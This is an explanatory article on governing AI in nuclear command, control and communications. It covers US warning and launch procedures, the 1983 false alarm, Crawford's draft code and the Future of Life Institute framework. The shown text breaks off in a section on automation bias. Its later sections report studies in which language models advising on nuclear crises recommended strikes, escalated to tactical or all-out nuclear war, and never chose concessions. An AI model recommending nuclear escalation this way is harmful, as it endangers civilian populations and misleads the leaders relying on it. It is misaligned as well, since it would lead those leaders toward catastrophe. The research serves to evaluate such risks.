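# Artificial intelligence in a governance charter for nuclear command and control

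## How nuclear command and control works and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides whether to use its own nuclear weapons, and passes the order to the forces that hold them. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states), and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each runs its NC3 by its own rules, and no international agreement sets common ones. A governance charter would be a written set of common rules, binding or voluntary, and would have to settle what artificial intelligence may do in NC3 systems, which most governments barely describe in public.

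The United States has published far more about its system than the other eight nuclear-armed states, so the American system is the only one outsiders can trace from end to end. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces, and managing them from day to day. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) repeats an estimate that these functions rely on some 250 ground, space and airborne systems. Separate programmes added these systems over decades without an overall design, and the last big upgrade came in the 1980s.

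### From warning to launch

If a missile is launched from a silo on the far side of the Arctic, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engine within minutes. Later in the flight, radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, California and Massachusetts track it. Software compares the readings with preset thresholds for heat and trajectory. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a US rule that at least two independent sensor systems must report the threat before there is an alert. Practice may be looser at the very start. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of US modernisation by a former Pentagon space adviser, allows that the satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

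Next, a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the feeds, and software calculates where and when each missile will land. Officers then hold scripted conference calls. In the first, they evaluate the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, they hold a missile attack conference, which also covers the response, and in a final conference they oversee the sending of orders. In 1979, a training tape at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, set off a false warning of attack, but officers did not go beyond the first kind of call.

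The calls connect the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters that runs US nuclear operations. They can advise the president, but only he can decide. A military aide carries a briefcase with the war plans and communications gear, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card. He can choose a prepared strike plan or an option that planners have adapted to the crisis.

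The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, and sends it by several routes at once. One route is very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, so submarines can receive the order without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. The two-person rule requires two authorised operators to act, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with an authenticated code. Bombers can still turn back after this point, but land-based missiles cannot.

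All of this has to happen within the weapon's flight time. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

### Always, never, and the clock

The US Department of Defense requires its command system to ensure authorised use under all conditions and to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Specialists call the tension between these aims the always/never dilemma, because weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and never otherwise. Each lock or second key makes a rogue launch harder, but it can also jam or delay a genuine order. Measures that help ensure a genuine order is carried out can make unauthorised use harder to prevent. If an attack destroys the ground command centres, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under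 classified procedures. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort", which tell submarine captains what to do if all communications fail. Both arrangements keep retaliation possible by passing authority, or at least instructions, from the leader to others before anyone knows the circumstances.

Warning systems face the same tension. A sensitive threshold produces false positives, or warnings of attacks that are not happening, but an insensitive one risks a false negative, a real attack that goes unreported. No nuclear-armed state has yet suffered a nuclear attack, so every such alarm so far has been false. The main defence is the two-sensor rule. If, hypothetically, satellites and radars each showed a phantom attack on one day in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would err on the same day only once in a million days. Shared software or shared bad data would remove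 that independence, so Hays wants any algorithm that merges the feeds to preserve the separate indications from each sensor.

Under a launch-on-warning posture, a state can retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land, which matters most for missiles in fixed silos that an attacker can target in advance. This shortens the leader's time to decide to the flight time of the incoming missiles minus the time needed to detect and assess the attack, transmit the order and launch. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in a history of Russia's early-warning system that procedures under such time limits have to be "almost automatic", with little or no chance to recognise a false alarm. The US government does not reveal whether it would launch on warning, launch only after the first detonations, or ride out the whole attack. According to Hays, its plans contain elements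 of all three.

The case for AI in NC3 usually starts with the leader's short decision time. Hays argues that better and faster analysis of warning data could give more people more time to confer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop with 30 officials, academics and analysts, includes the objection that quick machine analysis may encourage quick decisions and leave the leader with less time. Participants also noted that a government can create decision time without AI, for instance by changing doctrine. That option deserves more attention than it gets. A state that gave up launch on warning would free its leader from the flight-time limit, which no algorithm can do, though it would put its silo missiles at risk. STRATCOM shows no interest in such a change. Correll, answering the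 Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* in autumn 2025 as the nominee to lead the command, opposed any lowering of the alert level of land-based missiles.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The best-known failure of a nuclear warning system occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false because he expected an American first strike to involve far more missiles.

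Sunlight is the most likely technical cause of the false alarm. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, and viewed the US missile fields at a grazing angle. Soviet designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds above the base could then reflect concentrated sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered something like a rocket plume. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but they note in its favour that a year later the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle.

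Accounts differ much more over what Petrov prevented. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from a Russian think tank, treats the heroic version as a media invention. It relies on a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that the satellites were still in trial operation and outside the control loop. On this account, Petrov's duty was only to report upwards to a centre that would check the alarm against other sensors, and his interviews contradict one another on several details. Forden and colleagues write that the satellites entered strategic command in the year of the alarm and that Petrov's centre was responsible for validating their warnings. The Russian article is polemical and relies heavily on one correspondent, so its claim about the control loop is hardly settled.

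Petrov was very likely not the only safeguard against a cloud triggering a nuclear war. Several levels of command stood between the bunker and any decision, and Soviet forces at the time were organised to retaliate after an attack had landed. But he did reject a computer's classification based on something the sensor data did not contain, his own idea of what a real attack would look like. Chatham House, the London policy institute, includes the episode among cases that show how far safety has depended on people as gatekeepers. The value of a human check in an AI-assisted system depends on whether the person still has such independent grounds for judgement and the time to use them.

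### How the nine systems differ

A charter drafted around the American system would fit some of the other eight nuclear-armed states badly. The United States and Russia both run huge networks that date from the Cold War, each under a single decision-maker, and must replace old parts without switching anything off. China, according to Saltini and colleagues, has a simpler system with less old hardware and can adopt new technology faster. India divides its Nuclear Command Authority into a Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, and an Executive Council that supports it. In Pakistan, the prime minister leads the National Command Authority, and a military-run secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters. Both South Asian states keep their command hubs close to the political capital, which simplifies control but creates single points of failure. Saltini and colleagues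 take much of this comparison from a 2019 survey, so the Chinese part in particular may be out of date.

The French president and North Korea's leader each decide personally whether to use nuclear weapons. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and publishes nothing about how it would control them.

Launch posture varies as much as structure. American silo missiles are kept ready to launch within the warning time. Britain's letters of last resort make sense only for a force that is expected to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. India and Pakistan are neighbours, and missile flights of a few minutes leave hardly any time to launch on warning, whatever software they use. These differences affect what an AI clause could require. A rule that satellites and radar must confirm AI-processed warnings would work only for a state that has both. A rule that protects the leader's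 time to deliberate would apply differently to a president deciding alone on a conference call than to a council.

### Three kinds of AI and where they sit

"AI" in this debate covers technologies of very different ages. Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers write, such as raising an alert if a heat signature exceeds a threshold. Machine learning extracts patterns from training data, so programmers don't write the rules, and often nobody can tell afterwards what they are. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems that generate text.

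The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, defined AI as the ability of computers to do tasks that traditionally required human intelligence. By that definition, American NC3 has contained AI almost from the beginning. The SAGE air-defence network, begun in the early 1950s, used computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s satellites were recognising missile plumes automatically. A charter that adopted this broad definition and banned AI from warning systems would prohibit equipment that has been in use for half a century.

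Saltini and colleagues, Hays, and the Federation of American Scientists between them give the following picture of the American system.

| Function | Rule-based automation already in use | Machine learning under test, proposed or inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic warning | Merging sensor feeds; alerts at preset thresholds | Missile Defense Agency experiments in telling missile tracks from clutter |
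| Decision support | Software that presents options and their consequences | Simulating an adversary's reactions; recommending courses of action |
| Targeting | Trajectory and launch-planning calculations | Re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives |
| Communications | Composing the emergency message once a person has decided | Defence research on software agents that detect and repair attacks on networks |
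| Maintenance and force management | Automatic reports on the readiness of forces | Predicting equipment faults |

Large language models have no settled role in nuclear command and control. The Federation of American Scientists found it unclear whether the United States was even considering generative AI for NC3. Its participants thought that related activities such as training, simulation and war-gaming might be ready for language models, but added that nobody understood the risks well. They were least worried about maintenance, where errors do little harm and people have time to check the output.

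Official statements show an intention to go further. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decision-making. He promised to keep a human in the loop (a person who must act) for everything critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Congress had already stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Correll, after becoming commander, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems alongside NC3 modernisation in a speech reported in Salem's trade-press article *STRATCOM*. None of these statements identifies a particular machine-learning system in use in NC3.

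Much of the rest is inference, and Saltini and colleagues describe their method as connecting dots in unclassified documents. For example, they expect AI in the next version of a naval data link, although the manufacturer does not mention it. They also think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That is thin evidence, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run warning or launch. At the Federation's workshop in February 2025, a nearly opposite view came up: much of American NC3 is too old to support modern AI in operations. The two views are compatible if machine learning is entering the edges of the system while the core still needs new hardware.

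The boundaries of NC3 are hard to locate, however, because most of its systems also serve conventional missions. The Pentagon is building a network called CJADC2 to connect sensors and weapons across all its forces and use AI to merge the data. The programme is for conventional war, but Hays considers its tools directly relevant to NC3. A model that the military approved for tracking conventional missiles could shape what a president hears about nuclear ones without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command. An AI clause that covered only dedicated nuclear equipment would not apply to such a model.

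It is hard to judge how much remains hidden. Before a satellite or radio system can become part of American NC3, the Defense Department certifies that it will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. The directives governing this certification are classified, as Hays notes, so outsiders cannot tell what requirements a machine-learning component would have to meet. None of the executive branch or congressional participants in the Federation's workshop knew of any process or measure for assessing a proposal to add AI.

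## What a governance charter is and what the existing draft says

A governance charter would commit several states to common rules on matters such as who may order a launch, how officers confirm a warning, and what software may do in the lead-up to a decision. Arms-control agreements have mostly limited missiles and warheads rather than addressing these matters. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* (Peter Hayes, 2021) identifies one exception in US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, which ban interference with "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors each side uses to watch the other. Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, is not Hays, the former Pentagon adviser.

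A charter can be a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. A state that breaks the treaty must stop the violation and make reparation. A charter can also be a code of conduct, which states promise to follow without a legal obligation. Either form goes further than a political declaration, in which leaders announce an intention without setting procedures. In November 2024, for example, the Chinese and American presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not specify who must do what to maintain that control.

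The word "charter" can mislead here, because the US military has also issued an NC3 charter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (CJCSI 5119.01C, 2007) divided work within the American armed forces. It made the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency the engineer for the whole NC3 system. It required STRATCOM to test the attack-warning system from end to end every year and circulate the results within 90 days. STRATCOM and the American element of NORAD had to approve any new or altered hardware or software in the warning system or connected to it, and STRATCOM had to certify the change. That wording would cover a machine-learning program that separated missile tracks from clutter.

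Such an instruction binds American officers, but it gives Russia or China no right to complain if STRATCOM skips a test. The Joint Chiefs can also replace it at any time, as they replaced the 2004 version with this one. A charter would add a commitment between states. It would still depend on internal directives, because an international promise changes nothing in a warning centre until someone writes it into the staff's orders.

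### From a workshop to a draft

The proposal for a common code goes back at least to January 2019, when fifty specialists met for two days at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) wrote in their report on the meeting, *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, that there were "no common standards of NC3 performance". They counted fourteen states with NC3 systems, made up of the nine nuclear-armed states and the five that host American nuclear bombs under NATO arrangements (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey).

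Peter Hayes opened the workshop with a list of steps states might take together. One was a multilateral NC3 code of conduct, modelled on the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles. Others were more modest, such as a shared vocabulary and better hotlines. Participants also heard that earlier attempts at cooperation had failed. The United States had tried to share the electronic locks on its weapons, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. Pakistan had turned down a similar exchange because it might have revealed the design of its weapons.

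Two years later Hayes argued for common rules by comparing NC3 to air traffic control. Nobody would accept airlines that flew without shared procedures, a common language and some exchange of radar data, yet nuclear-armed states run NC3 in roughly that way while watching and reacting to one another. He thought legally binding agreements were "inconceivable" for the time being and proposed a global code that could start as a dialogue about good practice. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear adversaries, unlike airlines, plan to disrupt each other's command systems, though they do share an interest in avoiding a launch by mistake.

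Lawyers supplied much of the content. The US Air Force classes NC3 as a weapon system, and some people at the workshop reasoned that states must therefore check its legality, as they must for any new weapon. William Boothby, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, wrote one of the workshop's papers, *Law, Targeting and Nuclear Operations* (2019). He and the German jurist Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg then produced a book on nuclear weapons law. Much of the book follows the layout of the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of the law on cyber warfare, with short numbered rules and a commentary under each (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021, *Introduction to the Book*).

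The book's last chapter, *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, covers what this law means for a state's own NC3 documents. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) advise states to build the law into their targeting procedures, orders and training, because a legal annex that changes nothing else has little value. They also argue that a submarine commander who receives an order to fire from a leader known to be unstable can no longer assume the order is lawful. The commander has to verify that it is, and should refuse if he cannot. The chapter doesn't mention AI. It comes closest in discussing unmanned vessels carrying nuclear weapons, where it recommends that a state declare whether it regards such vessels as warships before deploying any.

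Emily Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, turned this material into a draft code. Crawford's article *The Need for an International law-Informed Code of Conduct* appeared in the *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament* in June 2025, and the Nautilus Institute published an updated version under the same title in March 2026. Routledge lists a 158-page book by Crawford, *A Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2027), with one chapter on the lessons of non-binding instruments and another on the code.

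The same organization, the Nautilus Institute, helped to convene the workshop, funded Crawford's research and published the update. This does not count against the text, but it is still a scholar's proposal that no group of states has negotiated.

### The fifteen rules

Crawford states each rule in a sentence or two, then comments on how to carry it out. Rules 1 to 6 restate existing legal obligations, and she acknowledges that they draw heavily on Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg. Rules 7 to 15 recommend good practice.

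| Rule | What it would have states do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (law) | Refrain from any threat or use of nuclear force that breaches the UN Charter or customary law |
| 2 (law) | Follow the law of armed conflict in nuclear hostilities, and any other treaty that binds them, including those on nuclear-weapon-free zones |
| 3 (law) | Distinguish military from civilian targets, keep civilian harm in proportion, and avoid indiscriminate attacks and prohibited methods |
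| 4 (law) | Train nuclear personnel in the law of armed conflict, and commanders in their responsibility for subordinates |
| 5 (law) | Make sure operators know that they must refuse a manifestly illegal order |
| 6 (law) | Respect neutral states, which must observe the duties of neutrality themselves |
| 7 (practice) | Set up an accountable national command authority and apply a two-person rule to every launch decision and every step that follows |
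| 8 (practice) | Keep nuclear weapons away from the high command post and early-warning sites |
| 9 (practice) | Use dedicated NC3 communications that conventional forces do not share |
| 10 (practice) | Set up a secure hotline with other nuclear-armed states, such as the proposed CATALINK system |
| 11 (practice) | Leave a nuclear-armed state's high command and its national technical means alone |
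| 12 (practice) | Take no countermeasures or reprisals against a nuclear-armed state's NC3 |
| 13 (practice) | Keep technologies essential to NC3 from spreading beyond it |
| 14 (practice) | Keep humans on the decision chain and never leave a launch decision to AI |
| 15 (practice) | Create a body to monitor compliance |

The first six rules apply whether or not anyone adopts the code. The code adds a list of things that states should write down in advance. For example, Crawford wants each state to record whether it considers force lawful against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, and how it would estimate civilian harm. She also wants legal advisers involved at every stage that leads to a launch. Warning time is so short that this could only work if the lawyers had reviewed the strike plans beforehand, which her commentary also recommends.

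Crawford drew Rules 7 to 15 from the known practice of nuclear-armed states. In an interview for SBS's *New Australian call for global nuclear launch rules to avoid 'devastating' accident*, she said that many states had already adopted most of her rules, but conceded that some would reject certain ones. She seems too optimistic about at least two of the rules. Rule 7 would require two people to agree to a launch, so the United States would have to give up sole presidential authority to comply. Rule 9 would separate nuclear from conventional communications, but most American NC3 systems serve both.

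Crawford's commentary on Rule 13 would stop a state from sharing NC3 software and hardware with any other state's NC3, to keep attackers from studying it for weaknesses. Read literally, the rule would also forbid states from sharing electronic locks, an idea that participants in the 2019 workshop wanted governments to reconsider. A negotiated text would need an exception for safety devices.

In the same interview, Crawford listed a commitment to "no first strike" among the elements of a code, but none of the fifteen rules contains one. The difference matters because several nuclear-armed states reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first and would be much less likely to join a code that took that right away. The narrower draft fits better with the University of Sydney's *Global code urged to prevent nuclear launch errors amid AI threats* (2025), in which she described the code's purpose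 as "crisis prevention" and not disarmament.

### Why a code and not a treaty

Crawford argues that states have been moving away from multilateral treaties for at least 25 years, especially on security. The secrecy around NC3 makes it an unlikely subject for a new one. A code can also come into use faster because it needs no ratification, and it has a precedent in the Hague Code of Conduct, to which 144 states subscribe, five of them nuclear-armed.

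She adds that texts without legal force have shaped the law before, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. An older example is closer to her subject. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg recount that in 1923 a group of jurists drafted rules for air warfare, which states never adopted in binding form. One rule required aircrews to hold back if they could not hit a lawful target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Similar ideas became treaty law in 1977, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A non-binding draft can therefore prepare the way for binding law, but in this case it took 54 years, and air forces destroyed dozens of cities during the Second World War in the meantime.

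One objection to the code is that it binds no one. A government that ignores it owes no other state a legal remedy, and a leader can drop it in a crisis, when it would matter most. Crawford partly concedes this when she limits her hopes for the code to what "any non-binding instrument" can achieve. The objection matters little for Rules 1 to 6, since the law in them binds states anyway. It applies fully to both of the draft's AI provisions, because they are in the second part. Under the current text, a state that handed its launch decision to software would only be departing from recommended practice, unless it also broke some other law.

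Hayes points out that command systems are too opaque for anyone to verify limits on them, which he says is why arms-control treaties leave them out. If outsiders cannot tell whether a state is keeping its promise, making that promise legally binding adds less than it would for missile silos, which other states can count by satellite. A treaty would still add something, because ratification usually involves a parliament and military lawyers take a treaty more seriously than a code.

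A non-binding code looks like the sensible place to start, mainly because no treaty is available. Its practical force would come from national directives. If a government copied a rule into an instruction like the one the Joint Chiefs issued in 2007, its officers would have to obey it, regardless of the rule's status in international law. States could also make one short sentence on launch decisions binding and leave the rest as guidance.

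### The AI provisions

Crawford deals with AI in Rule 14 and in one paragraph of the commentary to Rule 7. Under Rule 14, NC3 systems should always have "humans on the decision chain", and states should not leave any decision to launch to AI software. The stated purpose is to avoid acting on false positives. She explains in the commentary that AI systems are imperfect, can carry bias and lack a human's awareness of the situation. Under Rule 7, she advises states not to use automation or AI in place of the two people who must agree to a launch.

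The commentaries to Rules 7 and 14 do not quite match. Under the Rule 14 commentary, AI is "never" to make launch decisions, but the advice under Rule 7 applies "at present", which suggests that better technology might one day justify a change. The Rule 7 advice also covers automation in general, whereas Rule 14 covers only AI, and Crawford defines neither term. The Rule 7 commentary refers readers to Rule 15, on the monitoring body, for further guidance, but this is probably a numbering slip for Rule 14. The conflict between "never" and "at present" needs to be resolved, because a state that wanted to automate one of the two keys could rely on the weaker wording.

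Rule 14 sets a low minimum. Under this rule, a program could merge satellite and radar data, report a 97 per cent chance that an attack is under way and recommend a particular strike plan. The president could then read the summary and approve the plan four minutes later. Humans would be on the decision chain, and nobody would have left the decision to software, but the program would have determined what the president believes, which option he sees first and how urgent the situation seems.

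Crawford illustrates the rule with the false alarm of September 1983, but that failure came at the warning stage, long before any launch decision. Rule 14 would keep someone in the chain without giving that person the independent grounds for doubt that Petrov had. The draft also has no equivalent of the American two-sensor rule.

The fifteen rules give advice no more attention than they give warning. A state could follow all of them and still let a language model draft the president's briefing. Earlier in the article, Crawford discusses corrupted or insufficient data, bias that a system picks up from its builders, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but none of the rules addresses these problems.

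The rules also do not require anyone to test AI before use, repeat the tests after a software update or record failures. The 2007 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff was stricter than Crawford's draft. It required certification of every software change that affected the warning system, along with frequent technical tests and exercises under the most realistic conditions possible. The technical criteria for those tests were in separate documents, so the instruction alone could not serve as a model. But it shows that a military can operate under a general duty to test and certify, and can publish that duty without revealing how the system works.

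Crawford's rules also leave out suppliers. They refer to nuclear personnel and civilian staff but never to contractors. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, Crawford's legal source, want states to exercise proper control over everyone who does nuclear-weapon work on their instructions, including contractors' employees. Rule 13 restricts the spread of essential NC3 technology, but it would probably not cover a commercial model that also writes advertisements and computer code, because its commentary concerns software unique to NC3.

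The draft's treatment of AI is thin, in part deliberately. Crawford wanted rules short and flexible enough for every nuclear-armed state, with the detail in the commentary, and AI is one of many dangers she covers. The Rule 14 sentence is also the easiest part for governments to accept, since several already say much the same. But a charter with only that sentence on AI would regulate the one use in NC3 that hardly any government defends, and not the uses that militaries are developing.

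### A framework for AI alone

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (February 2025) covers much of what Crawford leaves out. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote this policy brief with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The brief grew out of the Normandy P5 Initiative, an unofficial dialogue among experts from the P5 countries. The Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran the dialogue from January 2022 to December 2024, with four in-person meetings, several online conferences and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. The talks began with catastrophic risks in general and gradually narrowed to AI and other technologies in NC3.

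The brief has five parts: principles, a prohibition on using AI to attack or tamper with other states' nuclear systems, voluntary measures at home, international collaboration, and a joint political declaration. The declaration would follow up on the P5 statement of January 2022 on avoiding nuclear war. Leaders could issue it first and leave officials to work out the rest, or the official P5 talks on nuclear risk could lead to it.

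Its principle of human control covers earlier steps than Rule 14 does. People would have to keep control of assessing AI outputs, as well as of the decision to launch. A state that used probabilistic AI to detect threats or support decisions would need another source of input for comparison. It would also have to "airgap" launch command from warning and decision support, leaving no electronic connection between them. A faulty warning program could then not set off a launch by itself, though it could still mislead the person who passed its conclusion to launch command.

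The comparison requirement is the most useful addition, but it is loosely worded. The brief does not require the second source to be independent of the first, and agreement between two programs that read the same satellite feed would prove little. The brief's voluntary measures come closer to a solution by suggesting research on redundant algorithms that do the same task but are trained on different data. A drafter could combine the two ideas and require a second source that shares neither sensors nor training data with the first.

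The Future of Life Institute and its partner want regular national audits of AI in NC3, and international standards for testing, evaluating and verifying it. They also propose joint guidelines on deployment, crisis exercises that include AI, and a channel for states to quickly tell each other about a malfunction. The brief outlines these measures but does not specify how often a system may fail, who may halt its use, or what an auditor would be allowed to see.

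The brief lists ten obstacles to agreement, including secrecy, mistrust, the fear of losing an advantage, and the possibility that governments do not yet know how they will integrate AI into nuclear command. It acknowledges that demanding transparency about algorithms may be "utopian" and leaves that for the distant future. Meanwhile, it promotes explainability, meaning that operators should be able to understand how a system reached its output. It also expresses doubt about whether future algorithms will allow effective human control. The brief would still allow AI systems to support nuclear decisions, which needs a stronger defence than it provides if those systems are "not predictable, reliable, or verifiable", as it states.

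Crawford wrote for every nuclear-armed state, and partly for states without nuclear weapons, while the framework would begin with the P5 and extend to the other nuclear-armed states only after those five had agreed. That would leave out India and Pakistan at first, despite the very short missile flight times between them, but five governments with an existing dialogue on nuclear risk are easier to bring together than nine.

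Companies barely appear in either document. The framework comes closest to setting duties for suppliers where it would have developers of AI-enabled weapons trained in humanitarian law. Neither text would oblige a company to disclose how it trained a model, report a fault it discovered later, or give warning before an update changed the model's behaviour. A government that bought its software would need all three kinds of information to carry out the audits the framework recommends.

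## How AI can fail in nuclear command, and whether general rules cover it

A charter needs separate clauses on AI only if three things are true: AI fails in ways that older software does not, those failures can affect a launch decision even when a person makes it, and general rules, such as those on reliability and who may give an order, do not cover those failures.

### Where machine learning goes wrong

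An engineer can, at least in principle, find out why a conventional program raised an alarm by following its instructions from input to output. A machine learning system cannot be traced this way because, as Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, everything it has learned is stored in a vast set of numbers. An officer who doubts its alarm therefore has no steps to check and must look for evidence elsewhere.

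Software also needs examples to learn from. Examples of missile launches are plentiful, since states test missiles and launch space rockets every year. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier ones. But there have been no nuclear attacks on nuclear-armed states, and very few nuclear crises. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, add that this shortage pushes developers towards large language models, which learn from text. Much of the text on nuclear war is untested theory. So software may be good at recognising a missile launch but have almost no basis for judging whether a war has begun.

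The data can also be wrong because of carelessness or tampering by an adversary. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew a decision-support system's output, and that the system's opacity would make the fault more likely to affect decisions. Lin points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they have something true to compare it with. Operators can check within weeks whether a program correctly predicted that a pump would wear out, but a prediction of how an adversary will react to a nuclear threat may be tested only once, too late for anyone to correct it.

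Some of the dangers that people blame on AI predate it. Lin argues that an AI merging all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because the tape produced the same readings a real attack would. The conventional software of 1979 made the same mistake, and people caught it because they could look beyond the sensor data. Removing those people would be as dangerous with any other kind of program as with AI.

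### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models would behave as nuclear advisers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which state the model was advising, added alarming sentences to some versions, shuffled the options and asked every question five times. Across all 151 scenarios, they collected about 380,000 answers.

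Nuclear use made up under 2 per cent of the models' escalation answers, and nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The inconsistency of the answers is a bigger problem for anyone who has to certify such a system. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent of the questions a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this inconsistency arose because the researchers ran the models with a moderate amount of randomness, which a military could turn down. The system would then give the same answer each time, but its user would no longer see how close it had been to giving a different one.

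In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 crisis games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, from a token one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

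GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. But a nuclear adviser would work under time pressure, so a test without deadlines could make a model look safer than it is.

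Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's move with a harsher one without the other player knowing. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. It had described one of those choices, a set of tactical strikes, as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A state that assessed only its software's recommendations would miss this kind of failure, in which a risky recommendation leaves no margin for a mistake elsewhere.

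The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a rival with no possibility of retaliation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a side that was already certain to win. It recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when given the same English prompt and told to reason in Japanese. Most of the other models recommended a launch nearly every time in any language. The nine nuclear-armed states do not share a working language, so a test result in one state's language might not hold in another's.

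All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results are a useful check on them. It launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, but chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. A game of many turns offers more chances to escalate than a single question, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the set-ups clearly drive much of the difference. Touchent's prompt stated that the leadership expected to win and was designed to make launching the best move. Payne gave the players victory conditions and gave one side a leader inclined to take risks. Jensen and colleagues included "no escalation" among the options.

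None of these rates estimates how often a real system would recommend a nuclear strike. The studies involve no officials who read the advice and push back, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. A military would add its own instructions and documents, and developers replace models within months. The games also provide almost no evidence about strategic warning, where the software sorts sensor readings and does not write advice. They do show that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Rivera and colleagues reached a similar view in 2024, using earlier models that escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern in wargames between invented nations.

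### How the error gets past a person

A person who reviews the output might catch such errors. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used advice from a machine. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, either from an AI or from a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source had been extensively tested.

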